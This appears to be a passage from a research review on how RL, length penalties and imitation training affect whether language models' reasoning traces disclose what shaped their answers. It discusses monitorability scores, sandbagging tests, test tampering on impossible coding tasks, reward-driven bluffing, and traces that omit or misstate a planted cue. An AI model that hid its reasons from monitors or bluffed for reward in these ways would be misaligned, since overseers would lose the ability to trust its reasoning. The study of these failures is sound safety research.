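| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is the difference between the starting model and the best copy from the first 300 steps. Picking the best of several noisy scores produces some gain even if training changes nothing, so the 0.06 for science is weak evidence of any rise. The later figures are measured from that early peak, so part of the loss for mathematics may only reflect a peak that was high by luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains of 0.15 or 0.17. However, the score also skips every question on which the hint has no positive effect, so the set of questions it covers changes as training changes which hints work.

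The averages also hide some declines. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and much more on coding questions. It caused a similar drop on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The prompt in that test warns the model that it will be deleted if it shows advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the monitor checks the trace for signs that the warning influenced the model. The same reward for correct answers thus raised or lowered disclosure depending on the training questions.

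Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other data, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 in the run without instruction-following data. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.566 and 0.420. The two-stage runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, but the other data had added so little after step 300 that the extra steps probably don't explain the difference.

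Better task performance doesn't fully explain these gains. Across saved copies, task performance and disclosure were only weakly correlated, positively for some subjects and negatively for others. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on instruction following alone, it became much worse at its tasks, but its disclosure improved. Many traces influenced by the hint still omitted it at the end of training, since even the best score was 0.639 on a generous scale.

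### Why a reward for answers might raise disclosure

Xiong and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is sharpening, in which reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer ways of responding. This lowers the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Copies with lower entropy usually had higher scores, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. The second is attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Copies that scored higher gave more weight to the prompt while reasoning and while answering, and less weight to the trace while answering.

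Both findings are correlations across saved copies of the same models, and many things change together during training. Sharpening can't favour disclosure in general, because it strengthens whichever habit is already more common. g-mean² combines detections with false alarms over many questions, so it can't show whether the gains came on questions where the model already tended to mention the hint.

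The attention result suggests a more specific explanation for the benefit of instruction-following data. A model that restates the constraints in its prompt is probably more likely to satisfy them, so the reward would favour traces that go through the prompt item by item. Such a model would also come across the hint and might mention it, even though doing so isn't rewarded. This explanation requires a habit learned on one set of questions to spread to others, which can happen when all questions share the same parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed an effect of that kind in a tiny multiplication model that writes no traces. Training amplified a wrong answer that was rewarded on most questions and suppressed one that was rewarded on few.

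Other experiments by Xiong and colleagues fit the sharpening account better. They trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Its average score was 0.39 after training on problems it usually solved and 0.21 after training on problems it usually failed. When few attempts succeed, the reward has little to reinforce. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. This limit caps the length of a response but doesn't reduce the reward for each token used, so the result is weak evidence about length penalties.

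Xiong and colleagues note that the shift of attention from the trace to the prompt could also mean that a model mentions the hint in its trace but computes its answer directly from the prompt. The trace would then be informative without causing the answer. To test this, they replaced the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. Copies of Qwen3-4B with higher g-mean² scores generally followed the altered conclusion more often. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

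### Two large training runs at OpenAI

Guan and colleagues applied g-mean² to much larger models, with three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt and look for signs of its influence. Several are more natural than a professor's hint, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis added to a medical case.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe have only a few routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of three pieces of relativity theory, and the monitor checks whether the trace shows any of them.
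- Outcome-property tests use tasks whose result reveals what the model did. If the code for an impossible programming task passes its tests, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor looks for evidence of that decision in the trace.

All three mainly detect omission. Guan and colleagues explicitly don't require the trace to match the model's internal reasoning, so a trace that misstates the reasons passes if the monitor can still predict the behaviour. Another problem is that wrong answers in the process tests don't show which route the model took, so the researchers fix the true negative rate at 1 and measure only how often the monitor finds a valid route behind a correct answer.

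Guan and colleagues followed early versions of OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max through reinforcement learning. In both runs the average monitorability score rose considerably at the start and then stayed largely steady, except for a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce monitorability at this scale. The early rise resembles the one in the small models, so it is less likely to be a quirk of either study.

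Guan and colleagues stress that the conclusion rests on two runs. Neither run isolates the effect of the reward. The score largely rose and fell with the number of tokens in the traces, so the rewards may have affected disclosure mainly by changing how long the models reasoned. OpenAI didn't reward the style or content of the traces in these runs, but the researchers can't rule out that rewarding the answers indirectly influenced the traces. The runs are therefore good evidence about how OpenAI trains its models, but weaker evidence about rewards for correctness alone.

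An average over many tests can also hide a drop on some of them. During the o3 run, the score fell on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two of them added hints to multiple-choice questions, and Guan and colleagues attributed those declines to shorter traces. The third tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which the model had almost stopped doing, so the score had become mostly noise. In a separate check, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping three topics out of its trace, and the score fell on only one of 13 evaluations. A model could therefore learn to omit something specific while its average stayed the same.

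### When the answer does not need the trace

Training did make traces less reliable in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations, with a reward for correct answers and a small reward for format. A judge model checked whether the conclusion in each trace matched the final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the share of responses that were correct and had a matching trace often fell. This happened even on questions with no misleading text.

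Zhao and colleagues call this match "faithfulness", but they say they don't mean a true account of the model's internal process. They didn't test whether traces omitted a hint. In one of their examples, the trace supports one option and the model then gives the other. This is closer to misstating the model's reasons than to omitting them, although a reader can see the mismatch by comparing the trace with the answer. The decline in faithfulness is compatible with the rise that Xiong and colleagues found, because a model can mention more hints while the conclusions of its traces match its answers less often.

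The most likely explanation is that the models hardly need a trace to answer these questions. Zhao and colleagues took five models that other groups had trained from the same starting point and made them answer after an empty trace. On four of five benchmarks, accuracy rose or fell by less than 2.5 points. If a model can read the answer off the image, a trace with the wrong conclusion doesn't reduce its reward. The mismatch can then grow even if the traces get no worse, because training improves the model's direct answers without requiring the traces to improve too.

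The reward would then be a cause of the growing mismatch, but only because it improved the answers. It is uncertain how regular the effect is. Zhao and colleagues saw consistency decline with several mixtures of training data, but warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than between datasets. Consistency recovered when they rewarded the model only for correct answers with matching traces.

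Yu and colleagues tested the same explanation with text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its traces before and after. For causal importance, they cut each trace short at every token and checked whether the probability of the final answer changed. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without it. The trace counted as sufficient if the model gave the same answer both times.

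Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17, so training did not consistently raise or lower either property. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and the correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. These results are roughly what to expect from a reward that preserves existing behavior, and they are the clearest support in these experiments for the view that rewarding only the answer leaves poor reasoning traces uncorrected.

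Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer the same puzzles without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those that reasoned first, and on average 5 percentage points better. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. Both properties improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

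Low sufficiency is a form of omission in which the trace leaves out the working rather than a hint. In puzzles that ask for a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Low causal importance is harder to classify. It means that the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. The trace then misrepresents the process only if it presents a derivation as the source of the answer.

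### Right answers with false steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how models reach right answers in mathematics by bad reasoning, which an answer reward does nothing to discourage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for correct answers, and four annotators went through solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. The annotators sorted the flaws into six types:

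| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle step: the right expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Assuming something unproven that turns out to be true | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Most of these flaws may be accurate records of careless work, so they are not evidence of misrepresentation. Miracle steps, however, omit the model's reasons. In one solution, the model tries two pairs of functions that don't satisfy an equation, then proposes the right pair without showing what led to it. If the model writes "therefore" before the right pair, it also misrepresents that pair as a consequence of the earlier steps.

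Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers. To test this, they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Across the four benchmarks, the model's 64 answers included the right one for between 33% and 73% of problems.

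The model clearly has some access to answers that doesn't depend on its written reasoning. It may have memorised them in pretraining, but that is less certain, and Mang and colleagues describe the link as correlational. A model might also use features of the question to narrow down the possibilities. Either way, the written reasoning omits the source of the answer.

Their method rewards the model for the quality of the whole solution instead of only the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six flaws. A smaller model is trained to mark solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10, and those marks become the reward. The rubric-trained model produced 71% fewer miracle steps than the model trained on answers alone (50 instead of 175). Ignored conditions fell from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from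 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

This comparison shows that the choice of reward affects how many miracle steps remain, but not that rewarding answers created them, because it covers two trained models and not the model before training. If the shortcuts came from pretraining, as Mang and colleagues think likely, rewarding answers didn't remove them and may have made them more common.

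The fall in miracle steps is also ambiguous. A model could earn a high mark by recalling the answer and then writing a sound derivation to fit it. The count of miracle steps would fall, but the model would now be misstating how it got the answer instead of omitting it. The large gain in sound solutions suggests that the model did learn to produce better mathematics, though it may not have used those derivations to reach its answers. Repeating the direct-answer test and then altering steps in the new derivations would help to show whether the answers depend on those steps.

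Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave larger models 32 questions on which their own model, rewarded only for its answers, had never reached a correct answer by sound reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers had chosen the questions to provoke such flaws, so these rates aren't typical.

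False steps also occur when a model answers from a document. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that training small reasoning models on outcomes alone made unsupported statements in their traces worse. Even before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that the document supported 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its traces were free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences were incidental, and the share of traces without any rose to 39.1% when Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer.

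These statements, too, may accurately record the model's mistakes, and Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They took cases where the model had answered correctly despite making an unsupported statement, and wrote new questions based on that statement. The model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them, which suggests that many of the statements reflected real misreadings. The figure is somewhat high because they kept whichever of five candidate questions produced the most errors. Their result is a warning that rewarding answers can spread false content through a trace, but it provides little evidence about whether models misrepresent their reasons.

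### Bluffing in the answer

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that a reward can teach a model to say things that conflict with what it has worked out internally. They ask a model whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. Running tests can't confirm that a program is correct, because the tests may miss a bug. The model therefore gets the reward every time it answers "correct", even when it is bluffing about a buggy program.

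Suppose a bluff earns a reward of 1, an accepted bug report earns 1.2, and 70% of the model's reports are accepted. Reporting a bug then earns 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 on average, so training favours the bluff. If an accepted report earns 1.6, the average is 1.12 and training favours honesty. In seven sets of experiments with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run ended in wholesale bluffing when honesty had the higher average reward. Runs in which bluffing had a slightly higher average reward sometimes recovered, because the model got better at writing valid reports before it stopped submitting them. When the reward for bug reports was three times the break-even level, two coding models made the opposite error and ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

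The bluff is in the answer, so the result doesn't show a model omitting or misstating its reasons in a trace. Bottman and Oblomkov had fine-tuned the coding and logic models to begin each response with the verdict, so no earlier reasoning could disclose or hide anything. In the school mathematics experiment, the unchecked response was "I don't know", which is also an answer. A model that reasoned first might even write "I can't find a bug, so I'll say it's correct" and get the same reward.

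Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe to the activations of a model that decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. After training had taught the model to bluff, the same probe could still distinguish puzzles where the statement follows from those where it doesn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly between 92% and 99% of the time. The model's activations therefore still carried a distinction that its answers no longer reflected. But this training directly rewarded the false verdict, which a reward for correct answers doesn't do.

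### Writing a trace to order

To hide something in its reasoning on purpose, a model has to control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this control by telling models, for example, to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters in their reasoning. Thirteen reasoning models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept doing so.

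During reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 lost more than nine-tenths of its ability to follow such instructions. If that holds for other models, rewarding only the answer makes deliberate concealment harder, which counts against the idea that this training teaches models to hide their reasons.

This evidence is less relevant to ordinary omission. Leaving out the professor's opinion requires no control over the trace, because the model can write about something else. The test also measures whether a model can follow an instruction to change its reasoning, which may differ from what it would do if concealment earned a reward. The decline comes from a single model trained only on mathematics, which may have become worse at following instructions in general. Giving the saved copies the same instructions for their final answers would show how much of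 the decline was specific to the trace.

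## Experiments that shorten the reasoning

Long reasoning traces are slow and expensive to produce, so developers often train models to write shorter ones, as Moonshot did with a length penalty for Kimi K2. Admitting that a hint influenced the answer takes tokens, so this training favors leaving it out. Consistent with this, longer traces were generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. But Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that much shorter traces usually revealed an outside influence about as well as before. The main exception was when they asked for extremely short traces.

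### Ways to shorten a trace

A reward for correct answers alone doesn't encourage brevity. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Developers can encourage brevity in several ways, which differ in how much reward the model loses for adding a one-sentence disclosure of, say, 20 tokens.

The bluntest way to shorten reasoning is to set a fixed limit on length. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives no reward to a response that is unfinished at the limit, and lowers the limit over several rounds of training. It halved the reasoning length of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME problems, while performance dropped by only 2%. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cut output length by over 70% with a similar cut-off, after improving other parts of the training algorithm. Under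 such a limit, a sentence disclosing the model's reasons reduces the reward only if it pushes the response over the limit. If the limit is 4,000 tokens, a trace of 1,000 tokens can include that sentence without penalty.

A penalty on length itself charges for every token. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by

1 − α × σ(z)

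where z is how many standard deviations the response is above the average length of correct responses to the same question, σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, adding 20 tokens to a response of average length costs about 0.001 if the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens, and about 0.05 if it is 20 tokens. A short disclosure is therefore expensive only on questions where the model's responses are already close in length.

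GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make even a weak length penalty strong. Arora and Zanette show that if every attempt at a question is correct and the rewards are evenly spread between 1 − α and 1, the shortest attempt gets an advantage of √3, however small α is. They left the division out of their own method because dividing shortened responses too fast and accuracy fell sharply.

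Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 method gives the model a target length for its response. The exact version of L1 penalizes an extra 20 tokens only if the response has already reached that length.

Fine-tuning on shortened traces trains the model to imitate them, with no penalty involved. As a comparison for their own method, Arora and Zanette sampled eight solutions to each problem and trained on the shortest correct one. A trace with a disclosure would be slightly less likely to be the shortest, so this selection could make disclosures rarer. *TokenSkip* (2025) instead ranks the tokens in each trace by importance and deletes the lowest-ranked ones before the model imitates it. Whether a disclosure survives depends on the ranking, which can be wrong. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that TokenSkip may delete tokens the model needs to finish its reasoning.

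### Three methods on three models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They used three methods:

- ThinkPrune, with a limit of 3,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 4,000 for the others.
- L1, which they tested with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group length penalty, which Moonshot had used for its earlier model Kimi k1.5. It rewards a correct response for being short compared with other attempts at the same problem.

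The three L1 targets count as separate settings, so each model has five settings and the study has 15.

The training problems were ordinary mathematics with no planted hints, so the penalties never acted directly on a disclosure. The experiment tests whether a general habit of brevity, learned on mathematics, removes disclosures elsewhere. It can't show what would happen if hints appeared throughout training and the model were penalized for every disclosure, which is the case the reward arithmetic describes.

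### Predicting the model's other answers

The study's first measure, called faithfulness, is how much a trace helps someone predict the model's answer to a related question. Three other models are given a question and the model's answer, both with and without the trace. They then predict its answer to a similar question, such as one about a patient with the same record except for a higher genetic risk of diabetes. For the original Qwen3-8B, the trace raised their accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is a gain of 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, so the score is about 30%.

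| Model | Before training | ThinkPrune | Group penalty | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. But on Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune cut the traces by 42% without a significant loss, and the group penalty cut them by 65% while the score rose. Shorter traces are also a poor explanation for the losses in other settings, since among the L1 settings on Qwen3-8B, the shortest target gave the best score and the longest gave the worst.

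This score can fall even if the traces stay the same word for word, so a fall doesn't measure how much the traces omit. If a model answers A to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however complete the trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that the trained models had mostly become less consistent. The change in the score correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with the change in trace length (0.46).

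The largest losses were on a diabetes dataset. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. With an L1 target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. The traces still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. They overstate how consistently glucose determined the answers, but if the variation that glucose doesn't explain is random, there may be no hidden reason missing from the traces.

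Inconsistency explains over half the loss in most of the settings where the score fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets. The traces also became less useful on pairs of questions where the model changes its answer. Even before training, they slightly misled the predictors on these pairs. In one trace, Olmo3-7B set aside a patient's low genetic risk and settled on glucose, yet its answer flipped when only the genetic risk changed. Training lowered the predictors' performance on such pairs by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. Some of this drop may come from traces that omit or misrepresent minor factors, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

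### Finding the cue in a shorter trace

The second measure tests omission more directly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues and used g-mean², the score from OpenAI's tests, to check whether a monitor could detect the cues' influence from the trace. One set of cues revealed a user's views, to see whether the model would change its answer to please the user. The other added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer".

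For the cues about users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces tended to open with a summary of the user's profile and connect it to the answer. Disclosing these cues is part of how the model approaches the task, and it takes only a sentence.

Results on the medical cues were more mixed. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three fell by more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B, which went from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss was related to how much the traces had shrunk from the model's original length, and their final length was not the deciding factor. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. Several models also followed the medical cues more often after training, so a lower detection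 rate could leave more influenced answers unexplained.

The two Qwen models failed differently. When Qwen3-8B gave the answer the cue favoured, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the cue in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the 512-token target. Some of those answers would have been the same without the cue, but such a large rise suggests omission. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Where the cue had decided the answer, these traces misstated its role.

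*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. The study supports this by showing that a model can become harder to predict while still admitting that a user's views shaped its answer.

### A length penalty that increased disclosure

In another experiment with Qwen3-4B, disclosure increased after a length penalty. The experimenters used Arora and Zanette's formula on about 2,400 mathematics problems, then ran the hint test on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. A judge model counted a trace as disclosing only if the trace used the hint as a reason.

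Disclosure rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. The same happened with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The most heavily trained Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original, so shortening the reasoning this much doesn't necessarily make a model omit its reasons.

The penalty may have increased disclosure only by making short traces more common, if the original model's shorter traces already disclosed more. The experimenters tested this by comparing traces of similar length. The penalised model still disclosed more, and the change in length didn't account for about 59% of the increase. They couldn't convincingly explain this remainder. Rewarding correct answers may have caused part of the rise, as it also raised disclosure in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, but that wouldn't explain why stronger penalties had larger effects. The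 disclosure rate may also have changed because it covers a different set of questions after training.

Another possible explanation is that crediting the professor takes fewer tokens than inventing a derivation. A model with a strong habit of giving some justification may therefore switch from inventing a derivation to crediting the professor, rather than give no justification. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

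### Shortcuts and other side effects

The same penalty made Qwen3-4B take more shortcuts. The experimenters gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time, while the penalised model was right 84% of the time. With about 100 attempts per model, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In half of its failures, the penalised model had checked paragraph by paragraph instead. The traces of those failures show this cruder method openly, so they record careless work without omitting the choice of method.

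A coding task produced a clearer omission. The model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most compressed version often stopped writing when it reached the place where the function had been. A judge that read the traces found no sign of a decision to stop early. Performance recovered fully when the experimenters reordered the code so that a later part needed a change, so the model had been skipping text that only needed copying.

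Training for brevity can also change behaviour that has little to do with length. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained for brevity with their originals on safety, hallucination and performance across 29 languages. For Qwen3-8B, the exact version of L1 reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, but it raised multilingual accuracy from 65.9% to 68.2% and slightly improved recognition of unanswerable questions. TokenSkip reduced safety less but lowered multilingual accuracy to 60.3%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly affected safety but reduced recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%.

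These scores measure the answers, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the traces disclosed what had influenced the answers. They suggest that training for shorter traces may overwrite earlier safety training or remove room for deliberation, but they tested neither explanation. Their results are still a reason for caution about the disclosure experiments, because disclosure may change after this kind of training for reasons other than trace length.

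### Asking for less reasoning

A user can also shorten a trace without further training, by capping it or by asking the model to be brief. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), the choice of method matters in experiments because a cap changes only the number of reasoning tokens, while a switch that turns reasoning off or an "effort" setting also changes the text the model receives. Asking for brevity doesn't always shorten the trace. When Zeng and colleagues added "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions, its traces shrank on multilingual questions but grew from 682 to 880 tokens on harmful requests. For a similar reason, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which studies biased answers at different reasoning budgets, measures the tokens a model uses rather than relying on the budget it was given.

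In the L1 experiments, all three length targets use the same trained model, and only the number in the prompt differs. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for 3,000 tokens, its traces stayed near their original length and the monitor did only slightly worse on the medical cues. It did much worse when they asked for 512. The shorter request therefore triggered the drop, although training had taught the model to comply with such requests.

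Results with the group penalty support this interpretation. On a general-knowledge test, it shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 78% with no number in the prompt, almost as much as the 82% cut with the 512-token target, but it didn't cause the same large loss on the medical cues. The 512-token target also reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 89% to 69%, while the group penalty left it at 90%. A model that has to stop before it has worked out an answer may rely on the cue and have no room left to discuss it.

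Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the omission of reasons to tight token limits, but their experiment doesn't show this, because they sampled more traces instead of longer ones. They avoided longer traces because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue may put it in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

### Do invented derivations become rarer?

Disclosure of the hint rose in the Qwen3-4B experiment. This fits the prediction that penalizing every token makes invented derivations rarer, because a trace that credits the hint has less need for an invented derivation.

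An earlier search for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor" suggested that the models Arora and Zanette had trained disclosed the hint less as the penalty grew. The Qwen3-4B experimenters largely reproduced those figures, but using a stricter judge, they found that traces relied on the hint more openly as the penalty grew. If both trends held for the same prompts, the traces that became rarer would be those that mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason, including denials. However, the experimenters had to move the hint within the prompt to reproduce the earlier figures, so the two trends may not be comparable.

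The results with the 512-token target count against the idea. In one medical question, the cue favoured the wrong drug. The original Qwen3-8B's reasoning gave the cue as the reason for choosing that drug, while the reasoning of the version trained with the target made a clinical case for it without mentioning the cue. Qwen3-4B's false claims of confirmation also became more common under the same target. Leaving out the cue or falsely claiming confirmation doesn't take many words. "Colleagues correctly identify" is no longer than "I'll go with my colleagues", so a length penalty does not favour the honest version.

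L1 rewards a model for using tokens up to the target, so it is a weak test of a penalty on every token. Mathematics training is also poorly suited to finding the effect, because the model needs real derivations to get the answers right and may keep writing derivations on questions where they don't help it reach the answer. Length pressure probably discourages long invented derivations, but the model can still write short ones. Neither experiment counted invented derivations separately before and after training, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

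## Experiments with imitation of written reasoning

A length penalty discourages a model from inventing derivations, but imitation can train it to invent them habitually. Experiments support part of the prediction that copying worked solutions teaches a student model to misrepresent how it reached its answers. Students reason worse and tend to state their answers earlier when they learn from traces written by a model that could see the answer. But researchers have rarely checked whether the student's derivations produce its answers.

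### Where the recorded traces come from

Some recorded reasoning comes from people. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) used AQuA, a collection of 100,000 algebra word problems, each with an explanation in ordinary language.

Today, the reasoning traces used for training more often come from a stronger model, called the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual method, called distillation. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each question, the developer discards the traces with wrong answers, and the student model learns to reproduce the rest. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also filtered traces before training models to imitate them.

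The filter leaves no reasoning to copy on questions the teacher gets wrong. For these, a developer can show a model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. STaR, a method from 2022, does this for problems the model has failed to solve (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*). Other developers produce reasoning this way for whole collections of questions and answers. The filter keeps these traces because they end at the right answer.

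Suppose the question asks for two whole numbers that add up to 31 and multiply to 234. A model that doesn't know the answer might try 10 and 21, then 11 and 20, then 12 and 19, and finally 13 and 18. A model that has seen the answer could write this instead:

"234 is divisible by 13, so let's try 13. The other number must be 31 − 13 = 18. And 13 × 18 = 234, so the numbers are 13 and 18."

Every statement about the numbers in the trace is true, but the model tried 13 because the prompt supplied it as the answer. The trace omits this and presents 13 as a discovery. The developer then removes the answer from the prompt and trains a student on the question and the trace. The student can't learn from this trace why it should try 13 before 2, 3, 6 or 9, which also divide 234.

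### Two studies from 2024

Two early studies of fine-tuning and reasoning traces, from overlapping groups, adapted the trace-altering tests of Lanham and colleagues. They called a trace faithful if the answer depended on it, but did not measure whether the trace omitted or misstated the model's reasons.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning had little effect on the faithfulness of GPT-4's written reasoning. Many of GPT-4's reasoning steps already had little influence on its answers, so fine-tuning had less influence to remove. The effect was larger in Llama-3-8B, whose answers generally depended less on its written reasoning after fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions.

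However, Lobo and colleagues included written reasoning in the training data for only one dataset, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The medical and common-sense data contained only questions and answers, and Llama models trained on them had less faithful traces than those trained on GSM8K. The study is therefore weak evidence about imitation, and it doesn't suggest that copying reasoning made traces less faithful. Some traces also broke down, as in one medical example where the fine-tuned Llama model wrote nearly the same sentence about eye pain at every step.

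Ley and colleagues had each model answer questions, selected the reasoning traces on which its answers depended most, and fine-tuned the model on those. On logic questions, GPT-3.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.40 to as much as 0.51, but on algebra it hardly changed. Llama-3-8B's score on the logic questions rose from 0.41 to 0.65 when it was trained on answers without reasoning, but to no more than 0.48 when it was trained on selected traces.

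They also report that training for faithfulness reduced accuracy by about 20% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Llama-3-8B, the comparison appears to be with the model trained on answers alone, which scored 75%. The models trained on traces scored between 50% and 61%, and the original model scored 56%. Most of the reported loss is thus the improvement over the original model that came from training on answers alone.

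### Measuring dependence on a supplied answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied traces like the one about 13 and 18. They took users' questions from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, together with responses from a strong model, Qwen3-Max. A smaller Qwen model saw both and wrote reasoning to connect them. The supplied answer was thus a whole response instead of a single number. They measured the trace's dependence on it, which they call anchoring, in three ways:

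- Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that reappear in the trace. It ignores words from the question and gives rare words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much seeing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much the finished trace helps a model predict the response.

Write Q for the question, A for the supplied response and R for the trace. If H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, trajectory anchoring is the average over the trace of

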